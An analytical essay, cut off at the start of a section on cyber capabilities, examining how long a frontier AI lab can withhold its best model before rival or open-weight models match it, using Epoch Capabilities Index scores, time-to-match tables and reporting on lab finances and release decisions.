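# How long a leading AI lab can withhold its best model before rivals catch up

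## Why close rivals might force a lab to release its best model

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. When one of them finishes a model stronger than any competitor's, it can sell access or keep the model for its own use. Selling brings in money, which these companies need a great deal of. Withholding the model also has advantages, which grow as models get better at AI research. A common view is that competition mostly settles the choice, because if rivals are only months behind, one of them will soon sell something as good, and a lab that withholds its best model will lose customers. On this view, the leader can withhold its model for about as long as its lead lasts.

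The leader at a given date is the lab with the most capable finished model, released or not. Withholding means keeping a finished model off general sale, whether only the lab uses it or a few chosen partners do too. The leader need not be the lab that the public thinks is ahead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how labs use their own unreleased systems, cites an Anthropic employee who said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and most people came to see OpenAI as the leader. The claim about Anthropic's model is one employee's word about their own employer, but nobody outside the company could have checked it at the time.

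### From training to release

A large language model starts as a network whose parameters are random numbers. In pretraining, the lab adjusts those numbers over weeks or months, on thousands of chips, until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model contains a lot of information but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the lab makes it usable by training it further on examples of good answers and on problems where a correct solution earns a reward. The lab also trains it to refuse certain requests.

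Around this point staff usually begin to use the model for their own coding and research. Meanwhile, the lab and sometimes outside evaluators test whether the model can help with things like cyberattacks and whether users can get around its safeguards. Finally, the lab releases the model by putting it on general sale, in an app or through an interface that lets other companies connect their software to it and pay by the amount of text processed. The test for general sale in the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, is whether pretty much anyone can buy.

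Delaney and Acharya (2025) report in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before the public sees them. GPT-4 is the best-known case. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, estimates that OpenAI finished pretraining it about seven months before release, and Stix and colleagues say OpenAI used it internally for six months. Buck also says that OpenAI kept o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. He counts from November 2023, when the project already existed, so OpenAI may have spent some of that time building the model rather than withholding it. The stages of development overlap, and deciding when a model is finished takes judgement. The date that matters for competition is when the lab has a model it could usefully put to work.

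Labs also release models in two forms. Customers can use a closed model, such as Claude or the models behind ChatGPT, only through its owner's service, so the owner sets the price and can withdraw the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so its developer can't take it back, and any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Fast Company Middle East reported that within a week of Anthropic's release of a new Claude Opus, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, which many people on social media called a cut-price Opus. Others soon downloaded GLM-5, compressed it and released a version that runs on a local machine without an internet connection.

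### Four ways of holding back

A lab can decide never to release a model. Safe Superintelligence says it plans to build only one product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues interpret this mission to mean that the lab will very likely not release any of the systems it makes along the way.

More often, a lab releases its model late. Some delay is unavoidable because testing takes time, but a lab is withholding a model when it keeps a usable one off the market. In August 2025, just after OpenAI launched GPT-5, Delaney and Acharya pointed out that the company had another model, which had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and would not release it for months.

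A lab can also give access only to partners. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to a chosen group of companies. *Release tension* (2026) compared the arrangement to an exclusive club.

The last way, which is harder to see from outside, is for the lab to keep its best model for internal work and sell an older or smaller one. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill asked how OpenAI could stop competitors from using its models to build their own, and a respondent thought this was the most likely plan. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* described how it might work. The lab would keep improving the models it sells through further training and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. Customers would get better and cheaper models every few months, but never the largest model from the latest pretraining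 run, and they might not notice that the lab was withholding anything.

One reason a lab might withhold its best model is safety. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic tells investors that it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will judge correctly.

A lab might also withhold its best model because rivals can learn from a model once it is on sale, and can even use it to build their own. Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A fast follower then buys access to GPT-8, uses it to train GPT-9, and takes the lead without having paid to develop the intermediate models.

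Computing power is scarce, and a lab's researchers can't use the chips that are serving its customers. A very large model may cost too much to run for millions of people.

Stix and colleagues argue that if a model can do the work of AI researchers, using it in-house could become far more valuable than selling licences to it. They imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions.

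### The argument that rivals set a limit

Against all these reasons stands an argument from competition, which goes like this:

1. The leader needs revenue from outside customers to pay for its computing power.
2. A rival will soon have a comparable model.
3. That rival will sell it.
4. Customers will move to the rival.
5. So the leader cannot withhold its best model for much longer than the gap between itself and the rival.

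A version of this idea appeared in a leaked Google memo that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in 2023. *Google We Have No Moat And Neither* warns that people won't pay for a restricted model when they can get an unrestricted one of similar quality for free. The memo is about open models and what Google could charge, not how long Google could keep a model secret, but in both cases what a company can do with its own model depends on what people can get elsewhere.

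The need for revenue is easiest to see in Anthropic's accounts, which the company made public in October 2026 when it filed a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it first sells shares to the public. Computing power is its biggest expense, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and took in $4.6 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Other estimates are higher (CNA gives more than $500 billion and Zvi roughly $800 billion), and TechCentral.ie notes that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double its own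 figure. Most of Anthropic's income depends on how much customers use its models, but many of its computing bills are fixed, so a year of weak demand would hurt its finances.

A few bad months might not force a lab to release its best model. Zvi points out that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, most of what it had ever raised. Revenue can also grow for a while without a new flagship. When a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* asked how labs could keep growing exponentially without releasing better models, the post's author suggested that existing models would keep gaining customers, that labs could show investors their unreleased systems in private, and that governments might provide funding. The same author gave only about a 10% chance that labs would stop wide release after the models of mid-2026. The best test of how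 badly labs need the revenue is the sales they gave up when they held models back.

People can roughly measure whether a rival will soon have a comparable model by comparing release dates and scores, both among the leading labs and between closed and open-weight models. The recent record looks like a close race. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that OpenAI seemed unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, that Google then became the lab to beat, and that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses by the spring. In late April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 returned to the top group of models on key benchmarks. Open-weight models follow about four months behind on average, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by TechCentral.ie. These comparisons cover only released models, so they would miss a much better model that a lab had kept internal.

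A rival that has a model must still decide to sell it. A lab that is behind has an obvious motive to do so, since the leader has left the market open. If even one developer releases its model's weights, anyone can sell the model. But a rival may have its own reasons to wait. *Release tension* reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their latest models in April 2026. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reported that in September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on labs to slow the pace at which models improve, but that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety a few days later. Cases like the one in April, where more than one lab held back at once, are the most relevant to the assumption that a rival will sell.

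Anthropic tells investors that its customers could leave. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its largest buyers have no long contract and can cut back or stop, Dagens PS reports. The company also says that new models drive demand and that being at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches, as worded in Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie. This shows that customers take up new models quickly, but not that they would have gone to another company if Anthropic had released nothing, since many of them may just have moved from one Claude model to the next.

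The third quarter of 2026 comes closer to a test. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% that quarter, down from 145% the quarter before, and Zvi attributes much of the slowdown to its models being weaker in practice than competitors' models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He mentions other possible causes, including a seasonal dip and customers' dislike of the data-retention terms on one model. If he is right about the main cause, falling behind for a quarter slowed Anthropic's growth considerably, though its revenue still rose. Price differences also make the effect of model quality harder to isolate. At Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different models, open models handled more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, yet nearly two-thirds of the money spent there still went to Anthropic.

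Buck thinks competition strongly limits how long a lab can withhold its best model. He thinks OpenAI probably can no longer withhold a leading model for seven months, though he expects a lab far ahead of the rest to feel less pressure. Stix and colleagues expect this limit to fail as models become able to automate research, with labs selling less and less of their best work. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* makes much the same prediction.

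### What "the gap" can mean

The argument's conclusion depends on what "gap" means, and the word could refer to several different lengths of time. Suppose two labs, A and B, have equally capable models.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Lab A has a usable model |
| 1 March | Lab A puts its model on general sale |
| 1 May | Lab B has a comparable model |
| 1 June | Lab B puts its model on general sale |

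A lab's release lag is the time between having a usable model internally and putting it on general sale. Lab A's release lag is two months and Lab B's is one.

The internal gap is the time between two labs finishing comparable models, whether or not either lab releases them. It is four months, from 1 January to 1 May. Only people inside the two companies could work it out.

The public gap is the time between the release of a model and the first release of a comparable model by another lab. It is three months, from 1 March to 1 June, and anyone can calculate it from the news.

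The withholding window is the time from the day the leader has a usable model to the day a rival sells a comparable one. Here it runs five months, from 1 January to 1 June, which is the internal gap plus the month Lab B takes to release. Lab A withheld its model for only two of those months. It could have waited until the end of May before customers could buy anything as good from Lab B, provided Lab B did not need to see Lab A's model to build its own.

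## Measuring the gap between the leading labs

Labs A and B had equally capable models by assumption. For real models, the usual way to judge when a rival has caught up is to score each model and count the days until another lab releases one that scores at least as high. This count is the first model's time to match. It measures the public gap, though its accuracy is limited by how well the scores measure capability.

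One test isn't enough to compare leading models, because it can't distinguish the best ones once they get nearly everything right, and different models have often been evaluated on different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by Epoch AI, avoids both problems by combining results from many tests into a single score per model.

### How the index works

The method comes from school exams. Suppose two pupils sat different exams, but some of their classmates sat both. The classmates' marks show which exam was harder, and that makes it possible to compare the two pupils. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, applies the same method with AI models as the pupils and benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, as the exams. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the ranking, funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers worked on it. Epoch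 AI's *Overview* describes the index itself as Epoch's independent product.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as models get better.

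A benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise with ECI. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. On ARC-AGI, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. Around the 50% mark, one ECI point is worth about five percentage points on ARC-AGI and two on WeirdML.

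Epoch estimates C, D and α for all models and benchmarks at once by finding the values that best fit the scores. It uses no information about who built a model or when. A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to get a score. Since the scale is arbitrary, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model's score comes with a 90% interval, which is about five or six points wide for the leading models of 2026.

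### From points to months

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score among released models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Starting the fit in April 2024 gives about 15 points a year. At either rate, one point takes roughly 25 days and seven points take about half a year. The best score among the older, non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year, so each point took two months. A three-point gap between two labs therefore represented much more time in 2023 than it does now.

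Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing of the scale comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. This is a good reason to be careful when converting points into months. The problem affects time to match much less, because that measure depends only on which of two models scores higher.

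There are also two different gaps to measure. On 12 August 2026 xAI released Grok 4.6, with a score of 156.15. The best model on sale that day was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.48. The gap in points on that date was 6.3, which at 14 points a year is about five and a half months. The gap in months at xAI's score is the time since the best model on sale was as good as Grok 4.6. Labs improve in steps, and no leading model scored exactly 156.15, so there are three ways to work it out:

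- **The next model above.** OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.22 and came out on 5 February, 188 days before Grok 4.6.
- **The next model below.** OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.07 and came out on 11 December 2025, 244 days before.
- **A fitted curve.** Epoch's trend line passes 156.15 around 10 January, about 214 days before.

The model that scored just above Grok 4.6 is the right comparison for questions about customers, because its release on 5 February was the first time they could buy something as good. The model that scored just below gives an upper limit on the lag, and the curve reduces the effect of when labs happened to release their models. All three estimates are longer than the five and a half months from the points gap, because Fable 5 was already two months old by August and the trend line had risen past its score to about 164.

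### Three lengths of time that people confuse

In a July 2026 study, Epoch AI measured how long each model kept the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 more models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reported this as a sign of much fiercer competition.

A model also loses the top spot when its own maker releases a better one, and customers who want the best model then still have to go to the same company. So we can't conclude that rivals now catch up in seven weeks. The table lists every model that set a new record, with scores and dates from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026. The last column gives the time to match, counted from those dates.

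| Model | Released | ECI | Days as top model | First match by another lab | Time to match (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.19 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.51 | 40 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.61 | 34 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 38 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 |
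| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.00 | 84 | o1-mini | 84 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.64 | 96 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.67 | 104 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.63 | 16 | o3 | 16 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.06 | 55 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.51 | 58 | Gemini 3 Pro | 161 |
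| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | 61 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.29 | 42 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.06 | 23 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.07 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.22 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 112 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.55 | 49 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 |
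| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.71 | 47 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.48 | 84 so far | none by 1 Sep 2026 | 84 so far |

In eight of the 17 changes at the top, OpenAI replaced its own model. GPT-5 is a typical case. It stayed on top for only 61 days, until GPT-5 Pro came out, but no other lab sold anything as good until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, 103 days after GPT-5. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-5 and everything after it, and Google had kept to its schedule, customers would have had no model as good as GPT-5 for those 103 days.

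The time that one lab stays on top is misleading in the other direction, because a lab can extend its lead by releasing new models. OpenAI led for 216 days, from 16 April to 18 November 2025, but it used four models, and GPT-5 arrived more than halfway through. Between December 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI led for 180 days, but Anthropic had matched GPT-5.2 Pro after 126 of them. OpenAI would have lost its lead that day if it had withheld the stronger models it released in the meantime.

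Excluding GPT-4 and the not-yet-matched Fable 5, the median time as top model is 48 days (about seven weeks), and the median time to be matched is 90 days. The seven-week figure therefore understates the public gap by about half.

The 90-day figure comes from only 16 models, and their waits are not independent. Gemini 3 Pro ended four of the waits. If Google had released it a month later, the waits for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro would have grown by about a month. Those for o3 and o3-pro would have grown by only six days, because Claude Opus 4.5 would then have matched them first. The last four completed waits get steadily shorter, from 126 days to 47, but this is weak evidence that rivals are getting closer. Two of them ended on the same day, with the release of Fable 5, and Fable 5 itself then went at least 84 days without a match.

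How long a lead lasts seems to depend on which lab holds it. Rivals took a median of about 104 days to match OpenAI's models after GPT-4, while the four records by Anthropic and Google lasted 84 days at most, and Google's two lasted 16 and 23 days. OpenAI was the lab that caught up in all four cases. It may have had a stronger model nearly ready each time, but release dates don't show whether it did.

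### How close is close enough?

The figure of 216 days for o3 depends on a difference of 0.15 points. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, 84 days after o3, and it scored 146.91 against o3's 147.06. That difference would be less than one percentage point on ARC-AGI, and the intervals for the two models are almost identical, at 145.34 to 148.51 for o3 and 145.27 to 148.54 for Grok 4. In practice xAI matched o3 in 84 days, more than four months sooner than a strict reading of the scores gives.

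A looser rule counts a rival as a match when it comes within one point, which is less than a month of progress at the current rate. This cuts the median wait from 90 days to 47. Some waits don't change. GPT-5's is still 103 days, because no rival came within a point of it before Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5.2 Pro's wait falls from 126 days to 56, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.09 points lower. Claude 3 Opus's wait falls to zero, because GPT-4 was already within a point when Claude 3 Opus came out.

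The shorter figure is probably the better guide to competition, because few customers would pay much extra for a difference too small for Epoch's intervals to resolve. It measures something different from Epoch's seven weeks, and the two are close only by coincidence.

Larger differences can also be uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. Opus 4.7 scores 155.93 (interval 154.11 to 157.74), and GPT-5.5 scores 158.67 (interval 156.41 to 161.45). The intervals overlap only at the edges, so GPT-5.5 is probably the better model, but its lead could be small. In its study of how long models lead, Epoch notes that some leads ended with differences this uncertain, and that several would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

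Epoch also refits the whole index as new data comes in, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that seven newly added benchmarks fed into the index. In Epoch AI's May 2026 edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.63, above GPT-5.4's 156.13, which would have made it a record-setter when Google released it in February. By September its score had fallen to 154.61, below GPT-5.2 Pro's, and it no longer appears among the record-setters.

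The measured wait for a rival to match a particular model can vary greatly between editions. In the May edition, Gemini 3.1 Pro is the first to match GPT-5.3 Codex, after 14 days. In the July edition, the first match is Claude Opus 4.7, after 70 days, and in the September edition it is Claude Opus 4.8, after 112 days.

The top of the ranking has changed in the same way. When Epoch first listed Fable 5 in June, it had 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160, as ProPakistani reported. GPT-5.5 Pro retook the lead in the July edition, by 161.29 to 161.00, and Fable 5 led again in September. Anthropic had therefore matched GPT-5.5 Pro in 47 days according to the June and September rankings, but had not yet matched it according to the July ranking.

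Differences in recorded release dates cause smaller errors. The September data put Gemini 2.5 Pro's release at 31 March 2025, which makes o1's time to match 104 days. An Epoch AI edition with data to December 2025 puts the release at 9 April, which would make it 113 days. Epoch's July study gives o1 98 days at the top.

A single time to match is therefore unreliable if it depends on a difference of less than a point or two, and the median is more reliable. The public gap since early 2024 has been roughly six weeks to three months, depending mostly on how good a rival's model has to be before customers treat it as equal.

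### How far behind each lab is

Time to match only measures how long the first rival takes to catch up. To compare individual labs, it helps to pick one score and see when each lab reached it. GPT-5's score is a good choice because it is 150 by definition and doesn't change between editions.

| Lab | First model to match GPT-5 | Days after GPT-5 | Best score by 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
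| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 103 | 157.12 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 182 | 162.48 (Claude Fable 5) |
| xAI | Grok 4.20, 17 Feb 2026 | 194 | 156.15 (Grok 4.6) |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 Apr 2026 | 244 | 155.16 (Muse Spark 1.2) |

OpenAI's best score by 1 September was 161.71, from GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

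Anthropic's 182 days again come from a near miss. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days after GPT-5 and scored 149.97, which was 0.03 points too low to count as catching up. If we ignore that difference, Anthropic was only six days slower than Google. The limit on OpenAI's lead therefore didn't depend on Google alone. If Google had not released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI would have gained almost no time, because Claude Opus 4.5 came out the following week.

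The order of the labs also changes quickly. Google had the best model on the market in November 2025. By August 2026 its best score, which came from a model in its smaller Flash line, only matched that of a model OpenAI had been selling for five months. Anthropic was slower than Google to match GPT-5 but had overtaken every other lab by June. A leader that wants to predict how long its lead will last needs to watch several companies, because a different rival may be the first to match its next model.

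### A second yardstick and the standings in late 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a different composite, the Intelligence Index, and also reports the cost of running a model on each task. On 1 September 2026, the index gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 65 at a setting below the maximum, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 63. These scores aren't on the same scale as the ECI, but the rankings can be compared, and both indexes had Anthropic models at or near the top at that point. Epoch ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro below Fable 5 and only 0.12 points above Opus 5.

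Fable 5.1 scored two points higher than Opus 5 but cost about 16% more per task at that setting ($2.72 versus $2.34). On its tests of office-style work, Artificial Analysis measured its highest scores yet for Fable 5.1 but considered it effectively tied with Opus 5. For a customer with a budget, a rival could match the leader by offering a slightly weaker model that costs much less, but neither index would count this as a match.

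By late November 2026, both OpenAI and Google had released newer models. Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered the Intelligence Index in second place. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released around 18 November, was a small improvement on Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. The second-place ranking comes from one index, and the gaps on the ECI show that recalculating scores can easily move a model from second place to first.

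### Leads that a general score hides

Many customers buy a model for one kind of work, and the labs can be much further apart on that work than their general scores suggest. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the company Mercor tested it on APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 solved 65.5% of the tasks at the first attempt and GPT-5.5 solved 40.8%, each with a margin of error of about 6 points. On the ECI, the two models are 3.8 points apart, equivalent to a gap of a little over three months.

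The gap is smaller in mathematics. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Neither benchmark is enough to show when OpenAI caught up in the field it tests. But a software company looking at the Mercor results in June would have had a much stronger reason to stay with Anthropic than the 0.77-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro suggests.

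A model can also match the leader at one kind of work while scoring lower overall. When Claude Opus 5 came out in July, its first ECI score was 159, two points below Fable 5's score at the time, but it matched Fable 5 on software engineering benchmarks, as the newsletter Smol AI reported. Both are Anthropic models, but a rival could do the same and take a leader's programming customers while still looking months behind overall.

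Epoch AI tries to capture these differences with separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Epoch scales all the fields to rise at the same pace as the general index, so the scores can show that a lab is unusually strong at coding but not whether coding is improving faster than everything else.

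The cybersecurity version adds 34 benchmarks that the general index doesn't use. It includes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. Mythos Preview has no general score, so none of the times to match in the table above include it.

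## Measuring how far open-weight models trail

In 16 of the 17 cases where another lab has matched a record-setting model, the first model to match it was closed. The exception was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China.

A rival that matches the leader with a closed model can withhold it too, or sell it for a while and then withdraw it. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that choice, and competition among the companies selling access pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in its July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that people can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on systems that nobody monitors.

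The open-weight lag therefore limits how long closed labs can withhold their best models before customers can buy something as good. This holds even if every closed lab withholds, provided that at least one open-weight developer can still catch up and still chooses to publish.

Open-weight models are already heavily used and cheap to run. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer interface handled at the end of March. At advertised prices, one long run of an AISI cyberattack test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

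Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves, though. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a Tom's Hardware article on a September 2026 Mozilla report. Most customers will instead rent such a model from a host, which is enough to put pressure on a closed lab's sales.

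### How Epoch arrives at four months

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Epoch AI, which in May 2026 put the average lag at four months. It covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and works like this:

1. For each day, take the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those released so far.
2. Look back through the models that have held the top score, and find the last day on which the top model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
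3. Count the days since then.
4. Average the counts over the whole period.

The result depends heavily on how "not significantly better" is defined. Epoch tests significance with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data used. Epoch draws benchmark scores at random from its own dataset, so that some appear several times and others not at all, then refits the whole index to the new sample, and repeats this many times. The open-weight model counts as caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. Epoch always compares the two models within the same sample, because a new sample can move both scores up or down together.

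This standard is easy to meet, since a closed model can come out ahead in 95% of the samples and still count as matched. Noisy scores make it even easier to meet, so an open-weight model can seem closer to the frontier partly because few people have tested it.

When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

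The release of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 shows how the rule can change the answer. Epoch's May edition gave it 151.60, the highest score of any open-weight model at the time. The closed models just above it were Gemini 3 Pro at 153.45, GPT-5.2 Pro at 154.19 and GPT-5.3 Codex at 155.89. The lag on the day of release depends on which of these it had caught:

- **None of them.** This is the answer under the strict rule. The last day on which the top model was no better was 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag is 154 days.
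- **Gemini 3 Pro.** If Kimi K2.6 won in 5% of the samples against it, the count starts on 10 December and the lag is 131 days.
- **Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro.** The count starts on 4 February 2026 and the lag is 75 days.

Less than three points separate Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2 Pro, but ignoring that difference can halve the measured lag. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Under the strict rule, which counts the difference, it had reached 192 days by 28 May.

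Epoch's estimate in points doesn't depend on what counts as a match, because it uses only the difference between the best closed and best open-weight scores on each day. That difference averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Epoch compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The gap in points fits the strict figure of six months better than the headline figure of four.

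### Counting from the day a model comes out

Epoch's method measures how long ago frontier models first reached the level of the current best open-weight model. A lab deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how long an open-weight model will take to match it, and that wait can be much longer.

Kimi K2.6 was also the first open-weight model to score above GPT-5. Measured back from its release, the lag is 154 days under the strict rule, because no closed model had clearly passed Kimi K2.6's level until Gemini 3 Pro. But GPT-5 had been on sale since 7 August 2025, so an open-weight model took 256 days to match it, while Google took 103. If every closed lab had withheld its models and Moonshot had kept to its schedule, customers would have waited about five months longer than Google's 103 days for a model as good as GPT-5.

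Open-weight models took even longer to pass OpenAI's o3. In the same edition, the first to do so was Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3. No open-weight model had matched Gemini 3 Pro by 28 May, 191 days after its release, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April, did not yet have a score.

The estimate of eight to nine months is rough because it rests on only two completed waits, both of which end with a Moonshot release. It also uses a strict standard for catching up. Both waits would be shorter under the 5% rule, or if customers were happy with a slightly weaker model at a much lower price.

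### Public and private tests

Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low because the index mostly misses unreleased closed models and because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, so developers can train a model on them, by accident or on purpose, or on many similar problems. A private benchmark is harder to train for because its questions stay with the people who run it. If open-weight developers work harder than closed labs to raise their scores on public benchmarks, those benchmarks will make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

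A comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, measures how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. Across about 110 such measurements, the gap in 2026 was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

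Training towards public tests is a good explanation for much of this, but other factors could also inflate the gap on private benchmarks. People who run private tests often use outside hosts for Chinese models to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and closed models may have had more exposure to the ARC-AGI tests. Both would help closed models pass thresholds early. All three reasoning tests in the comparison are also private, so the gap could partly reflect the subjects tested.

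The gap may be larger in ordinary work than on either kind of benchmark, because closed labs have more business customers and so get more feedback from real use. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones, where developers can raise scores by building training exercises that resemble the test.

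### The lag on cyberattacks

Cybersecurity has the most detailed estimates of any single field, because governments want to know how long defenders have before attackers can download a capable model.

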